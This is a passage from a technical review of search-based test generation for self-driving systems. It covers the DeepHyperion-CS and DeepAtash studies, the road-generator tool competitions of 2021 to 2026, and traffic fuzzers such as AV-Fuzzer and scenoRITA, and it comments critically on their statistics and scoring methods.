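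The study also reports that DeepHyperion-CS was up to 65% more efficient, a figure that comes from the digits, on the map of rotation and discontinuity. It compares the areas under two curves that show how the number of failing cells grew during a run. Suppose that in a ten-hour run one tool finds 20 failing cells at once after two hours, another finds 20 at once after five hours, and neither finds any more. The areas are 160 and 100, so the first tool is 60% more efficient by this measure. A 65% larger area does not mean that a search needs 65% less time. For driving, the area for failing cells was significantly larger than DeepHyperion's on the two maps with lateral position. The area for filled cells was larger only on the map of lateral position and turn count.

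### Stopping when the result is significant

Zohdinasab and colleagues repeated each digit experiment 30 times and each driving experiment 10 to 20 times. After ten repetitions of a driving experiment, they stopped as soon as the difference between the two versions was significant at the 0.05 level or the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its statistical power).

This rule makes a false positive more likely. If two tools are equally good, a single test has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference between them. After a non-significant result, the rule allows another run and another test, which gives random variation another chance to push the p-value below 0.05. A significant result ends the experiment, so later runs cannot reverse it. With two tests, after 10 and 20 repetitions, the chance of a false positive is about 8%. Testing after every repetition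 from the 10th to the 20th raises it to around 10%.

The rule also tends to exaggerate differences, because it stops collecting data when the gap happens to look large. This makes the medium effect on the map of lateral position and steering deviation more doubtful than the large effect on the map with turn count. The digit results do not have this problem, since every map had the same number of repetitions. The comparisons with other tools should be less affected, because the decision to stop did not depend on them. The researchers could have avoided the problem by fixing the number of driving runs in advance or using a stricter threshold for each test.

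### DeepJanus and AsFault on the same maps

In the 2021 comparison, DeepHyperion found failures in 53.4 cells of the behavioural map and DeepJanus in about 5, but the DeepJanus count used only the pairs of roads in its final archive. The follow-up counted DeepJanus's results both from that archive alone and from every road DeepJanus had simulated.

When only archived roads were counted, DeepJanus had significantly fewer failing cells than DeepHyperion-CS on all three driving maps. When every simulated road was counted, the two did not differ significantly on the behavioural map or on the map of steering deviation and curvature, and DeepJanus found its failing cells about as quickly on those two maps. DeepHyperion-CS was still clearly better on the map of lateral position and turn count.

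This comparison counts cells, so it suggests that the 2021 gap in the variety of failures, not just in their number, came mostly from what DeepJanus saved. Engineers who use DeepJanus unchanged still get far fewer kinds of failure. But a small change, saving every failing road, would remove much of the difference on two of the three maps without MAP-Elites.

The number of failing cells also differed greatly between the two studies. DeepHyperion-CS averaged only about 15 on the behavioural map, while the earlier tool it improves on had averaged 53.4. The researchers had trained a new network and rescaled the maps to a different set of roads, so counts of failing cells are comparable only within one experiment.

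AsFault, which evolves road networks, caused almost no failures in this experiment. The car drove at no more than about 25 km/h, and Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that AsFault may be better suited to higher speeds and longer roads. They had also replaced its rule for identifying failures with the one the other tools used, and divided its long roads into segments to place them on the same maps. AsFault had caused more lane departures than random testing in its own study, so the result here reflects these conditions more than its performance in the setting its developers intended.

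### Searching for failures in one cell

Both versions of DeepHyperion spread their simulations over the whole map, but an engineer sometimes cares about only one part of it. For example, a car in service might often meet roads with many sharp bends, when such roads were rare in its training data. To retrain the network, the engineer needs varied failures on these roads, but a feature map keeps only one road per cell.

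Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023), in *DeepAtash*, presented a tool for this task. The user specifies a target cell, and an evolutionary search tries to fill an archive with different failures from that cell. The search has three objectives:

- to bring the test's features as close as possible to the target cell
- to bring the system as close as possible to misbehaviour
- to make the test as different as possible from the nearest one in the archive

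The distance to the target is the number of cell widths between the test and the target along each axis, rounded up for each axis and then added together. Suppose the target covers curvatures from 0.06 to 0.08 per metre and steering deviations from 40 to 50. A road with a curvature of 0.11 and a steering deviation of 35 is one and a half cell widths too high on the first axis and half a width too low on the second. These round up to 2 and 1, so the distance is 3.

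Only tests in the target cell or within a distance of 1 from it can enter the archive. The tool adds every such test until the archive is full. After that, each new test competes with the archived test furthest from the target. If several are equally far away, it competes with the one most similar to the rest of the archive. The tool keeps whichever of the two competing tests is closer to the target. If they tie, it keeps the one closer to misbehaviour, and if they tie again, the more unusual one. At the end, the tool discards all tests that did not cause a failure.

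Because of the order of these rules, a harmless test in the target cell replaces a failure in the neighbouring cell, and the final step then discards the harmless test. For driving, the later version of the tool again gives all failures a fitness of −0.1. Failures in the same cell are therefore always equal on the first two criteria, and the tool chooses between them only by how unusual they are.

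DeepAtash's first experiments were on handwritten digits and on film reviews that a network had to classify as positive or negative. Zohdinasab and colleagues report that it found up to 29 times as many failures in the target cell as DeepHyperion did. The ratio averaged about 12 over nine targets for each task. In one digit cell, DeepAtash did worse, averaging 1.2 failures to DeepHyperion's 2.4. A network can classify an image in milliseconds, so these searches could try far more tests in an hour than a driving simulator allows.

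### Predicting how the car will drive

Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2024), in *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, adapted the method to driving by adding a surrogate model to replace most simulations. The new tool, DeepAtash-LR, uses linear regression, which predicts a value as a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

The inputs describe the shape of the road, for example by its control points. Three separate models predict mean lateral position, steering deviation and fitness. The tool calculates turn count and curvature directly from the road.

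DeepAtash-LR simulates every road during the first part of a run and uses the results to train the three models once. After that, it predicts the outcome of each new road and simulates only those predicted to fall in or next to the target cell. A road enters the archive only because of its simulated result, so a bad prediction cannot add a false failure.

The researchers compared linear regression with small neural networks, training both on two hours of simulation results. These are the average absolute errors on random roads:

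| Predicted value | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lateral position | 2.1 | 26.1 |
| Steering deviation | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Fitness | 0.31 | 0.21 |

They chose linear regression, although the network was better at predicting the fitness. If its inputs are the coordinates of the control points, a linear model cannot predict that a left bend and its mirror image are both more dangerous than a straight road. When moving a point to the left raises the predicted danger, moving it the same distance to the right must lower it by the same amount.

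The errors are also large compared with the cells. On the DeepHyperion-CS maps, with 25 cells per axis, a cell is about 2.2 units wide for lateral position and 8.5 for steering deviation. The surrogate is therefore wrong by about one cell on the first axis and more than three on the second. It can usually get close to a target lateral position, but has little chance of hitting a single cell of steering deviation.

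### Results on eight target cells

The driving experiment used a DAVE-2 network trained on 40 random roads, which then drove ten other random roads without a failure. Zohdinasab and colleagues chose eight target cells from maps that DeepHyperion-CS had produced. Two were high-risk cells, where more than 80% of the roads had caused failures. Three were lower-risk cells, and three were empty cells next to filled ones. Each search ran ten times for ten hours, with an archive of up to ten roads. The table shows the average number of failures per run that were exactly in the target cell:

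| Type of target | Axes | DeepAtash-LR | DeepHyperion-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Curvature, lateral position | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| High risk | Curvature, turn count | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Lower risk | Curvature, lateral position | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Lower risk | Curvature, turn count | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Lower risk | Turn count, steering deviation | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Empty | Curvature, lateral position | 4.7 | 0 |
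| Empty | Curvature, turn count | 7.2 | 0 |
| Empty | Turn count, steering deviation | 0 | 0 |

On average, DeepAtash-LR found about 60 times as many failures in the target cells. Both of its results for steering deviation are among the three lowest, as one would expect from the surrogate's large errors on that axis.

The ratio of 60 is an unreliable measure of the improvement because DeepHyperion-CS produced only five failures in the whole table, where an average of 0.1 means one failure in ten runs. Five more would have halved the ratio. The researchers also chose the targets from cells where DeepHyperion-CS had produced few roads or none, which almost guaranteed a low baseline. If failures in neighbouring cells count too, the averages are 5.3 and 0.95, and the ratio falls below six.

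DeepHyperion-CS also had to divide its ten hours among all the cells of a map, while DeepAtash-LR spent all ten on one cell. Ten hours per cell would be far too long to cover a whole map, so the two tools serve different purposes. The experiment does show that a directed search can fill cells that a search of the whole map misses. DeepAtash-LR found an average of 7.2 failures in a previously empty cell, and only one of the three empty target cells stayed empty.

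The failures should also differ from one another. To measure this, the researchers used t-SNE, which places similar tests near each other on a plane, then grouped the tests into clusters and counted how many each tool had reached. On average, DeepAtash-LR's failures in the target cells covered 47% of the clusters and DeepHyperion-CS's covered 8%. A tool that finds more failures will usually reach more clusters, so these figures partly repeat those in the table. They also depend on a t-SNE setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours considered for each test. The study set it to 0.1, although perplexity cannot be lower than 1 by definition. At that setting, the plane is unlikely to show much more than each test's nearest neighbour, so the clusters are weak evidence of variety.

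### How much the surrogate contributed

To test whether the surrogate was necessary, the researchers also ran the original DeepAtash on three of the eight targets, with the same ten hours per run. They used two search strategies, one with all three objectives and the other with only the distance to the target. None of the 60 runs found a failure in a target cell or next to one. With the surrogate, the average number of failures found in the target cell ranged from 1.7 to 6.4 across the same targets and strategies.

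Zohdinasab and colleagues attribute this to the time the surrogate saves, but the number of extra search rounds is too small to explain it fully. The original tool averaged 105 to 133 rounds per run, with ten new roads in each, so it simulated more than 1,000 roads per run. DeepAtash-LR completed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many rounds. An increase of this size would normally raise a small number of failures somewhat, but here the number rose from none to several.

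The results of DeepHyperion-CS are another reason for doubt. It has no surrogate and does not aim at any particular cell, yet it averaged 1.5 failures in or next to the high-risk target cell for curvature and turn count. DeepAtash aimed at that cell and found nothing there in 20 runs. Something other than slow simulation may have held DeepAtash back, possibly unsuitable settings, since the researchers had tuned them in trial runs of DeepAtash-LR.

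For targets defined only by curvature and turn count, the study did not test the simpler method of skipping every road outside the target before simulation and simulating all the rest. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement on these targets came from predicting the car's behaviour and how much from not simulating roads of the wrong shape.

Searching with all three objectives found more failures than minimising only the distance to the target. Across the eight targets, DeepAtash-LR averaged 3.8 failures per run in the target cell with three objectives and 2.5 with one. With neighbouring cells included, the averages were 5.3 and 3.1.

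### Adding failures to the training data

Failures on a feature map can show an engineer what is missing from the training data. Zohdinasab and colleagues placed the training roads on the same maps as the roads from DeepHyperion-CS and looked for cells with new failures. Some of these cells contained no training roads, and others contained only roads without a failure:

| Axes | New failing cells without training roads | New failing cells with training roads |
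|---|---|---|
| Lateral position, steering deviation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Lateral position, turn count | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Steering deviation, maximum curvature | 12.1 | 0 |

On the map of steering deviation and curvature, the search filled new cells, up to twice as many as the training roads had covered. However, all three maps have at least one behavioural axis, so a new cell does not necessarily mean a new kind of road. Training data in a cell also does not guarantee safety there, because another road with similar feature values can still cause a failure, as happened in the 9.5 cells in the middle row.

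This study did not retrain the network, but the later work on DeepAtash-LR did. Zohdinasab and colleagues divided the failures from the archives into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They added the training share to the original data and continued training the network for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. They repeated this ten times for each search run. The table shows the share of roads that the car completed without leaving its lane:

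| Axes of the target cells | Failures kept for testing, before and after | Original test roads, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature, lateral position | 0% → 75% | 100% → 99% |
| Curvature, turn count | 0% → 57% | 100% → 93% |
| Turn count, steering deviation | 0% → 58% | 100% → 100% |

The retrained networks drove an average of 63% of the roads on which the original had failed. This is a substantial improvement, but much smaller than in the experiments with digits and film reviews. Zohdinasab and colleagues report that in those experiments accuracy on the test failures rose from 0% to between 97% and 99.9%, and that accuracy on the original test data also rose slightly.

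Retraining may have made the driving network worse on the original test roads. Its success rate there fell by up to 7 percentage points, which the study describes as minimal and not statistically significant. But the test used only ten random roads, all of which the original network could drive, so the success rate could only stay the same or fall. Most engineers would worry about a network that leaves its lane on 7% of ordinary roads after driving all of them safely before.

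For the same retrained networks, the average steering error on recorded images of the original test roads fell from 0.0245 to 0.0192, although the car now failed on some of those roads. The average can fall even when a network gives a few bad commands in a difficult bend, and in a closed loop these are enough to take the car out of its lane. Engineers who retrain on archived failures therefore need to rerun the old test roads in the simulator.

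It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the choice of failures. The training and test roads came from the same searches, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble difficult roads met in service. The study did not compare the result with 20 more epochs on the original data alone, or with training on the same number of additional random roads. Either comparison would have shown whether the improvement depended on these particular failures or just on more training.

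## Competitions between road generators, 2021 to 2026

AsFault, DeepJanus and DeepHyperion were tested by their own developers, who also chose the driving systems, oracles and rival tools. Since 2021, researchers have also been able to enter their tools in competitions whose organisers run every entry under the same conditions. The first took place at SBST, a workshop on search-based software testing that became SBFT in 2023. ICST, a software testing conference, added a related competition in 2025.

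### The task

In the first four editions, entrants submitted programs that generated roads on which a car would leave its lane in BeamNG.tech. The goal was to make these failures as numerous and varied as possible. From 2022, the organisers gave entrants the driving systems in advance but kept the final settings secret.

One of the two systems was BeamNG.AI, the simulator's own driving agent, which tries to stay in the lane and close to the speed limit. The other was a DAVE-2 network the organisers had trained on BeamNG.AI's driving. A run failed when the share of the car outside the lane exceeded the tolerance.

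| Year | Driving system | Speed limit | Tolerance | Time per run | Runs per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | BeamNG.AI | 70 km/h | 0.85 | 2 h | 10 |
| 2021 | BeamNG.AI | None | 0.95 | 5 h | 5 |
| 2022 | BeamNG.AI | 70 km/h | 0.85 | 1 h generation, 2 h simulation | 10 |
| 2022 | DAVE-2 | 35 km/h | 0.1 | 1 h generation, 2 h simulation | 10 |
| 2023 | BeamNG.AI | 70 km/h | 0.85 | 3 h | 6 |
| 2023 | DAVE-2 | 25 km/h | 0.1 | 3 h | 5 |
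| 2024 | BeamNG.AI | 70 km/h | 0.85 | 3 h | 6 |
| 2024 | DAVE-2 | 25 km/h | 0.1 | 3 h | 6 |

### 2021: Frenetic and roads made of curvatures

In *SBST Tool Competition 2021*, Panichella, Gambi and colleagues (2021) compared five entries from four teams. They reported the number of failures, their sparseness, and the numbers of valid and invalid roads, but no overall score. They calculated sparseness with the DeepHyperion study's formula, but replaced the distance between cells with DeepJanus's road distance, applied to the 30 metres of road before and after each failure.

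Frenetic had the most varied failures and, with one other entry, by far the most of them. It uses a genetic algorithm that tries to drive the car as far as possible from the lane centre, with an extra mechanism that promotes varied roads. Unlike DeepJanus, it describes a road by its curvature at successive steps instead of by points on a map. If each step has length $\Delta s$ and step $i$ has curvature $\kappa_i$, the direction $\theta$ and position $(x, y)$ of the road follow from

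$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \kappa_i\,\Delta s, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + \Delta s\cos\theta_{i+1}, \qquad y_{i+1} = y_i + \Delta s\sin\theta_{i+1}$$

A 10-metre step with a curvature of 0.05 per metre turns the road by half a radian, or about 29°. Crossover can copy a bend into another road without distorting it, because curvature doesn't depend on where the bend is or which way it faces. But changing one value rotates all the road after it. If a straight step becomes a 29° bend, the far end of a 100-metre straight after it moves almost 50 metres, which can push the road off the map or make it cross itself. About a quarter of Frenetic's roads were invalid, the highest share of any entry, mainly because their turns were too sharp.

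Swat joins random straights and turns without evolving them, so it was the closest to a random baseline. It averaged fewer than two failures in two hours, and Frenetic found at least ten times as many. Deeper evolves roads with NSGA-II and the mutation operators of DeepJanus but did no better than Swat, so evolution alone was not enough to find more failures. Deeper tried to keep its roads short, which may have left the car too little distance to pick up speed.

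The remaining team drew its roads with Bézier curves and entered two versions, GABExploit to find many failures and GABExplore to find unusual ones. GABExploit found more than 80 failures in some runs and none in others. *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (2021) describes the team's own experiments, in which every trial had produced at least one failure.

### 2022: points for speed and valid roads

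Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues (2022), in *SBST Tool Competition 2022*, introduced a feature map to measure variety. It had ten intervals each for direction coverage and steering deviation, both calculated only on the 60 metres around the failure. They combined three values, each between 0 and 1, into one score:

$$\text{Score} = 0.6\,\text{Diversity} + 0.2\,\text{Efficiency} + 0.2\,\text{Effectiveness}$$

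Diversity is the number of cells in which a tool caused a failure, divided by the number of cells in which any tool caused one. Efficiency measures how fast the tool generates roads, and effectiveness is the share of its roads that are valid.

| Tool | BeamNG.AI | DAVE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 0.544 | 0.333 |
| WOGAN | 0.514 | 0.262 |
| FreneticV | 0.447 | 0.302 |
| GenRL | 0.237 | 0.211 |
| EvoMBT | 0.216 | 0.200 |
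| AdaFrenetic | 0.183 | 0.044 |

AmbieGen, the successor to Swat, won with both driving systems. Its NSGA-II search has one objective for danger and another for diversity. It estimates danger with its simplified car model, which *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes as a point following a road without lanes. AmbieGen still beat tools that learned from the real simulator during the run.

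WOGAN, one of those tools, used a method that Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres presented in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems* (2022). Blattner and colleagues explain that it uses neural networks to propose roads and estimate how dangerous they are before simulating them, and that the networks improve as results come in. WOGAN caused the most failures with BeamNG.AI but filled fewer cells than AmbieGen, which means that many of its failures were alike. More than half of its roads were invalid.

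WOGAN came second because it was fast. It needed only about 3% of the generation time and received 0.148 points for efficiency with each driving system, while no other tool received more than 0.001. FreneticV would have come second on diversity alone. EvoMBT's score of 0.200 with DAVE-2 came entirely from generating valid roads, since its diversity there was zero.

FreneticV and AdaFrenetic were both designed to produce fewer invalid roads than Frenetic. With BeamNG.AI, 0.2% of FreneticV's roads and 82% of AdaFrenetic's were invalid.

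### 2023: a map of 10,000 cells

In 2023, Biagiola and colleagues dropped speed and validity from the score. They added maximum curvature and mean lateral position to the map, so that four axes with ten intervals each gave 10,000 cells. A tool's score for run $i$ was

$$\frac{|C_i|}{|C_A|}$$

where $C_i$ is the set of cells in which the tool caused a failure during that run, and $C_A$ is the set in which any tool did so in any run. They averaged this over the runs and added the results for the two driving systems.

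| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Score | Failures, DAVE-2 | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 0.138 | 6.0 | 0.085 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 0.091 | 4.2 | 0.059 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 0.064 | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 0.043 | 1.4 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 0.006 | 2.4 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The published ranking has the two columns of scores swapped, which must be a mistake. It gives WOGAN a score ten times as high with DAVE-2, where it found 0.4 failures per run, as with BeamNG.AI, where it found 22.8. The swap doesn't affect the totals.

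CRAG, the winner, starts with a combinatorial model, which lists settings for the lengths and curvatures of a road's parts. It works through different combinations of these settings and searches for specific roads within each one, so it tries many kinds of road even if one kind is already producing failures. RIGAA, which came second, combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

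For both driving systems, the tools rank in the same order by score as by number of failures. With DAVE-2, each failure was worth about 0.014 points, whichever tool found it. The six tools found 73 failures across all their runs with DAVE-2, and judging by the scores, these filled about 71 cells.

This is expected with such a large map. CRAG generated 278 roads in an average run with BeamNG.AI, and its 43 failures could fill at most 0.4% of the cells. Even similar failures usually land in different cells. Two roads that differ by half an interval on every axis have about a 6% chance of sharing a cell on this map, compared with 25% on a map with two axes. The 2023 score was therefore close to a count of failures, and CRAG's win is weak evidence that its failures were more varied than those of other tools.

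### 2024: many failures in few cells

Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, kept the map but gave it only half the weight. For the other half, they grouped all failures into clusters by the same four features. A tool scored for the share of clusters it reached and for how evenly its failures were spread across them. They measured evenness by normalised entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{\log_2 K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

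where $K$ is the number of clusters and $p_j$ the share of the tool's failures in cluster $j$. The value is 1 if every cluster has the same number of failures and 0 if all failures are in one cluster.

| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Diversity | Failures, DAVE-2 | Diversity | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
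| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

OptAngle describes a road by the angles between segments of equal length. With BeamNG.AI, it found four times as many failures as CRAG, but they filled fewer than half as many cells in the large map. The map can therefore reveal when a tool finds this many similar failures, even though it showed little difference between the tools in 2023. The clusters gave the same ranking, but they use the same features as the map, so they don't independently confirm the result.

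AmbieGenVAE extends AmbieGen with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a road into a short code and rebuilds the road from it. Its developers trained the network on valid and varied roads, and the search alters the codes instead of the roads. About 97% of the resulting roads were valid.

All four winners, if Frenetic counts as the winner of 2021, had some way of producing varied roads. Several tools that did badly also had one, including OptAngle, whose search has an explicit objective for diversity, and RoadSign, which starts from a deliberately varied set of roads. A mechanism for variety helps only if it leads to different failures, and none of the competitions measured the effect of such a mechanism by switching it off in an otherwise unchanged tool.

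The results also provide little evidence about archives. The organisers used DeepHyperion's feature map to score the tools, but none of their reports describes an entrant that searches with MAP-Elites.

### 2025: selecting roads that will fail

By 2025, competitions had produced generators that could fill a test suite with thousands of roads, and that year's ICST competition tested tools that choose which roads are worth simulating. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) used SensoDat, a collection of 36 test suites containing 32,580 roads from AmbieGen, Frenetic and FreneticV, for which the simulation results were already known. For each suite, a tool could learn from 80% of the roads and then had to select those likely to fail from the remaining 20%, about 180 roads on average.

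| Tool | Roads selected | Share that failed | Simulation time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 67.8 | 80% | 65 s |
| DRVN | 14.0 | 74% | 73 s |
| Graph Selector | 72.3 | 54% | 116 s |
| CertiFail | 47.7 | 52% | 129 s |
| DETOUR | 68.4 | 47% | 124 s |
| Random selection | 88.2 | 38% | 156 s |

ITS4SDC scored best on both measures of cost-effectiveness. Neither measure penalises missed failures, so a tool could get a perfect share by selecting one road that is certain to fail. The measures understate ITS4SDC's lead over DRVN, because ITS4SDC selected roughly 55 failing roads per suite and DRVN selected about 10.

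In *ITS4SDC at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025) describe a road as a sequence of segments, each with a length and a change of angle. A long short-term memory network, which is designed for sequences, processes the road in both directions and estimates the probability that the car will stay in its lane. They chose this design because the position of a bend matters; a sharp turn near the start, for example, may be harmless because the car is still slow. DeepHyperion's structural map, which had no region of high risk, does not record where bends occur.

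Birchler and colleagues also reported a diversity value, but the tools, including random selection, did not clearly differ on it. They define it as an average of the curvature of the selected roads, so a hundred copies of one road would score the same as a hundred different roads with the same average curvature.

### 2026: putting the failures first

In 2026, both SBFT and ICST asked tools to put a whole test suite in order, with the roads most likely to fail at the front. The main measure is the average percentage of faults detected:

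$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} TF_i}{n\,m} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests, $m$ the number that fail, and $TF_i$ the position of the $i$-th failing test. If three of ten tests fail, the value is 0.85 when the failing tests come first and 0.15 when they come last. A random order averages 0.5.

Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, had only one entrant, ITEP4SDC, the successor to ITS4SDC. Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026), in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, had four more and included ITEP4SDC's earlier results for comparison:

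| Tool | APFD | Suites with a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 100% |
| ITEP4SDC | 0.79 | 14.3% |
| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 14.5% |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 100% |
| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 100% |
| Random order | 0.50 | 100% |

RoadFury, which uses a transformer network, was the best tool. ITEP4SDC and EagleSemble had similar averages only because those averages leave out the suites they could not order, about 86% of the total.

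RoadFury may have little room for improvement. If $m$ of $n$ roads fail, a perfect order has an APFD of $1 - m/(2n)$. The 2025 results for random selection suggest that about 38% of SensoDat's roads fail, so the best possible APFD would be about 0.81.

However, some tools may have been trained on the same roads used to test them. Gullu, Shah and Pfahl (2026) report in *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* that they trained their network on SensoDat, the collection from which the organisers drew the test suites. A high score could therefore come partly from memorising roads. The recorded results also cannot show whether a tool's predictions would still hold after engineers change the driving software, which is when they would normally rerun a test suite.

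APFD counts every failing road as a separate fault, and neither 2026 competition measured diversity, so a tool could get the highest score even if the failures it put first were nearly identical.

### What outside scoring can reveal

Developers often compare their own tools with results obtained under different conditions. Blattner and colleagues, for example, report that their generator, Frenilla, found an average of 509 failures in two hours. They compare this with Frenetic's 20 to 25 in the 2021 competition, but did not run Frenetic themselves. Their oracle counted a failure when 15% or 30% of the car was outside the lane (they give both figures), while the competition required 85%. Their two hours also covered only simulation, while Frenetic's included generating the roads. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the twentyfold gap comes from the tool.

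*Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) likewise compared a reworked version of Deeper with the published 2021 results and reported a considerable improvement. Deeper did not enter any of the next three competitions, so the organisers never tested the new version.

Competitions test every tool with the same oracle and time limit, and the organisers also publish the tools' failures, such as GABExploit's empty runs, AdaFrenetic's invalid roads and ITEP4SDC's missing orders. The rankings are still uncertain where scores are close, because each tool in the generator competitions had only five to ten runs per setting and simulation results can vary.

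Some of the organisers also had links to entrants. Stefan Klikovits, who helped organise the 2023 and 2024 editions, had developed Frenetic with the two researchers behind CRAG, as Group MMM's *Frenetic algorithm excels at SBST Competition!* shows. Jarkko Peltomäki, who co-invented WOGAN, co-organised the 2023 edition, in which WOGAN came third. There is no sign that either tool received special treatment, and the test framework is public, so other researchers can repeat the comparisons.

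## From empty roads to traffic, 2020 to 2026

A test generator for empty roads can vary only the shape of the road. Adding other vehicles and pedestrians gives the search many more values to choose. One highway map in the CARLA simulator has 372 places where a vehicle can start. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, calculated that five vehicles around the ego vehicle allow about 2.5 quadrillion starting arrangements, not counting differences in speed or heading.

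The other vehicles also move during the test. A scenario that sets a speed and a manoeuvre for each of two cars every second for 30 seconds contains 120 values, whereas nine directions are enough to define a DeepJanus road.

The ego vehicle may also not be at fault in a collision, since another car can rear-end it while it is driving correctly. A search that rewards every collision will produce more of these crashes. The count of traffic failures therefore depends on which collisions researchers attribute to the driving system and which of those they count as distinct.

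### AV-Fuzzer: distance between trajectories

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, tested Apollo 3.5 in the LGSVL simulator, on a freeway and on an urban road. Each scenario lists what the other vehicles do over time: change speed, stay in their lane or move to another. A genetic algorithm mutates single manoeuvres and swaps vehicles between scenarios. Its fitness is the lowest value during the run of the safety potential

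$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the ego vehicle can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres. If it has 60 metres of safe travel, $\delta$ is 10. If another car cuts in and leaves only 35, $\delta$ falls to −15.

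When its search finds a near miss, AV-Fuzzer pauses that search and runs five generations on mutated copies of the scenario, at twice the usual mutation rate. When the fitness stops improving, the tool restarts with a new population. It draws 1,000 random scenarios, works out the paths the other vehicles would take, and compares these with the paths in every earlier scenario, using one position per second. The most different scenarios become the new population. The comparison saves time because it needs no simulation, and each simulation takes 3.6 minutes on average.

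In 20 hours, AV-Fuzzer found 13 safety violations, a reinforcement-learning method found five, and random search found one. Li and colleagues sorted the violations into five types by the vehicles' trajectories and the likely defect in Apollo. In one type, a car overtakes, cuts in and slows down, and Apollo brakes too late because it did not predict the cut-in. In another, Apollo plans a long curve around two slow cars, keeps to it when they speed up, and hits the one that has the right of way.

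After 200 hours, AV-Fuzzer had found 59 violations, but still only five types. Li and colleagues took this as a sign of saturation. However, in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of Apollo on a single straight road and found five types with AV-Fuzzer but eleven with their own tool. A search can therefore stop finding new types long before it has found them all.

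The restart mechanism may be part of the reason. It compares the paths of the other vehicles, and very different paths can lead Apollo to make the same mistake.

### scenoRITA: clusters of violations

Users of AV-Fuzzer have to choose the road and the starting positions by hand. *SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) automates this step. Its tool, scenoRITA, describes each road user other than the vehicle under test by attributes such as start, destination, size, speed and type, all of which the search can change. Crossover exchanges attributes between two road users. If a pedestrian inherits a speed of 50 km/h from a car, the tool replaces it with a random speed that a person could reach. Route-finding algorithms then supply a legal path from start to destination.

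Each scenario lasts 30 seconds and has 10 to 30 other road users. The search uses NSGA-II with five fitness functions, one for each of its oracles:

- colliding with another road user
- exceeding the speed limit by more than 8 km/h
- driving on the line between two lanes for more than 5 seconds
- accelerating at more than 4 m/s²
- braking at more than 4 m/s²

To account for fault, the collision oracle ignores a collision if the other vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind or was on a lane boundary and so probably changing lanes.

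To remove duplicates, scenoRITA uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points. It groups collisions by the ego vehicle's location and speed, the side of impact, and the type, size and speed of the other road user. It groups other violations mainly by location, speed and duration.

Huai and colleagues ran scenoRITA on Apollo 7.0 with four maps of places in California, doing five 12-hour runs per map. It found 5,617 violations in 75,900 scenarios, and clustering reduced the violations to 1,146. Almost half of these (565) were slow lane changes. Apollo caused 122 collisions, about one per 620 scenarios, and clustering reduced these to 62.

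The figure of 1,146 overstates the variety. It is the sum over 20 runs that Huai and colleagues clustered separately, so a violation that occurs in all five runs on a map counts five times. Differences in location also separate failures that have the same cause. In one collision, Apollo's prediction module forecast that a slow vehicle would leave the road, and the ego vehicle drove into it. The same error on another street would form a new cluster.

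On shared maps, scenoRITA found 431 distinct violations to AV-Fuzzer's 7, and 305 to the 37 found by AutoFuzz, another evolutionary tool. The second comparison is uneven because Huai and colleagues could not run AutoFuzz for more than an hour at a time. AutoFuzz found its 37 violations in at most five hours, or at least seven an hour, while scenoRITA found its 305 in 60 hours, or about five an hour. AutoFuzz would probably have slowed in longer runs, but the totals alone are weak evidence of which tool is more efficient.

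### The same tool with no failures or 302

When Huai and colleagues reran AV-Fuzzer, one 12-hour run produced 190 collisions in 570 scenarios. None of the collisions was Apollo's fault under scenoRITA's rule. In 69 collisions, another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind, and in the other 121, another vehicle changed lanes recklessly.

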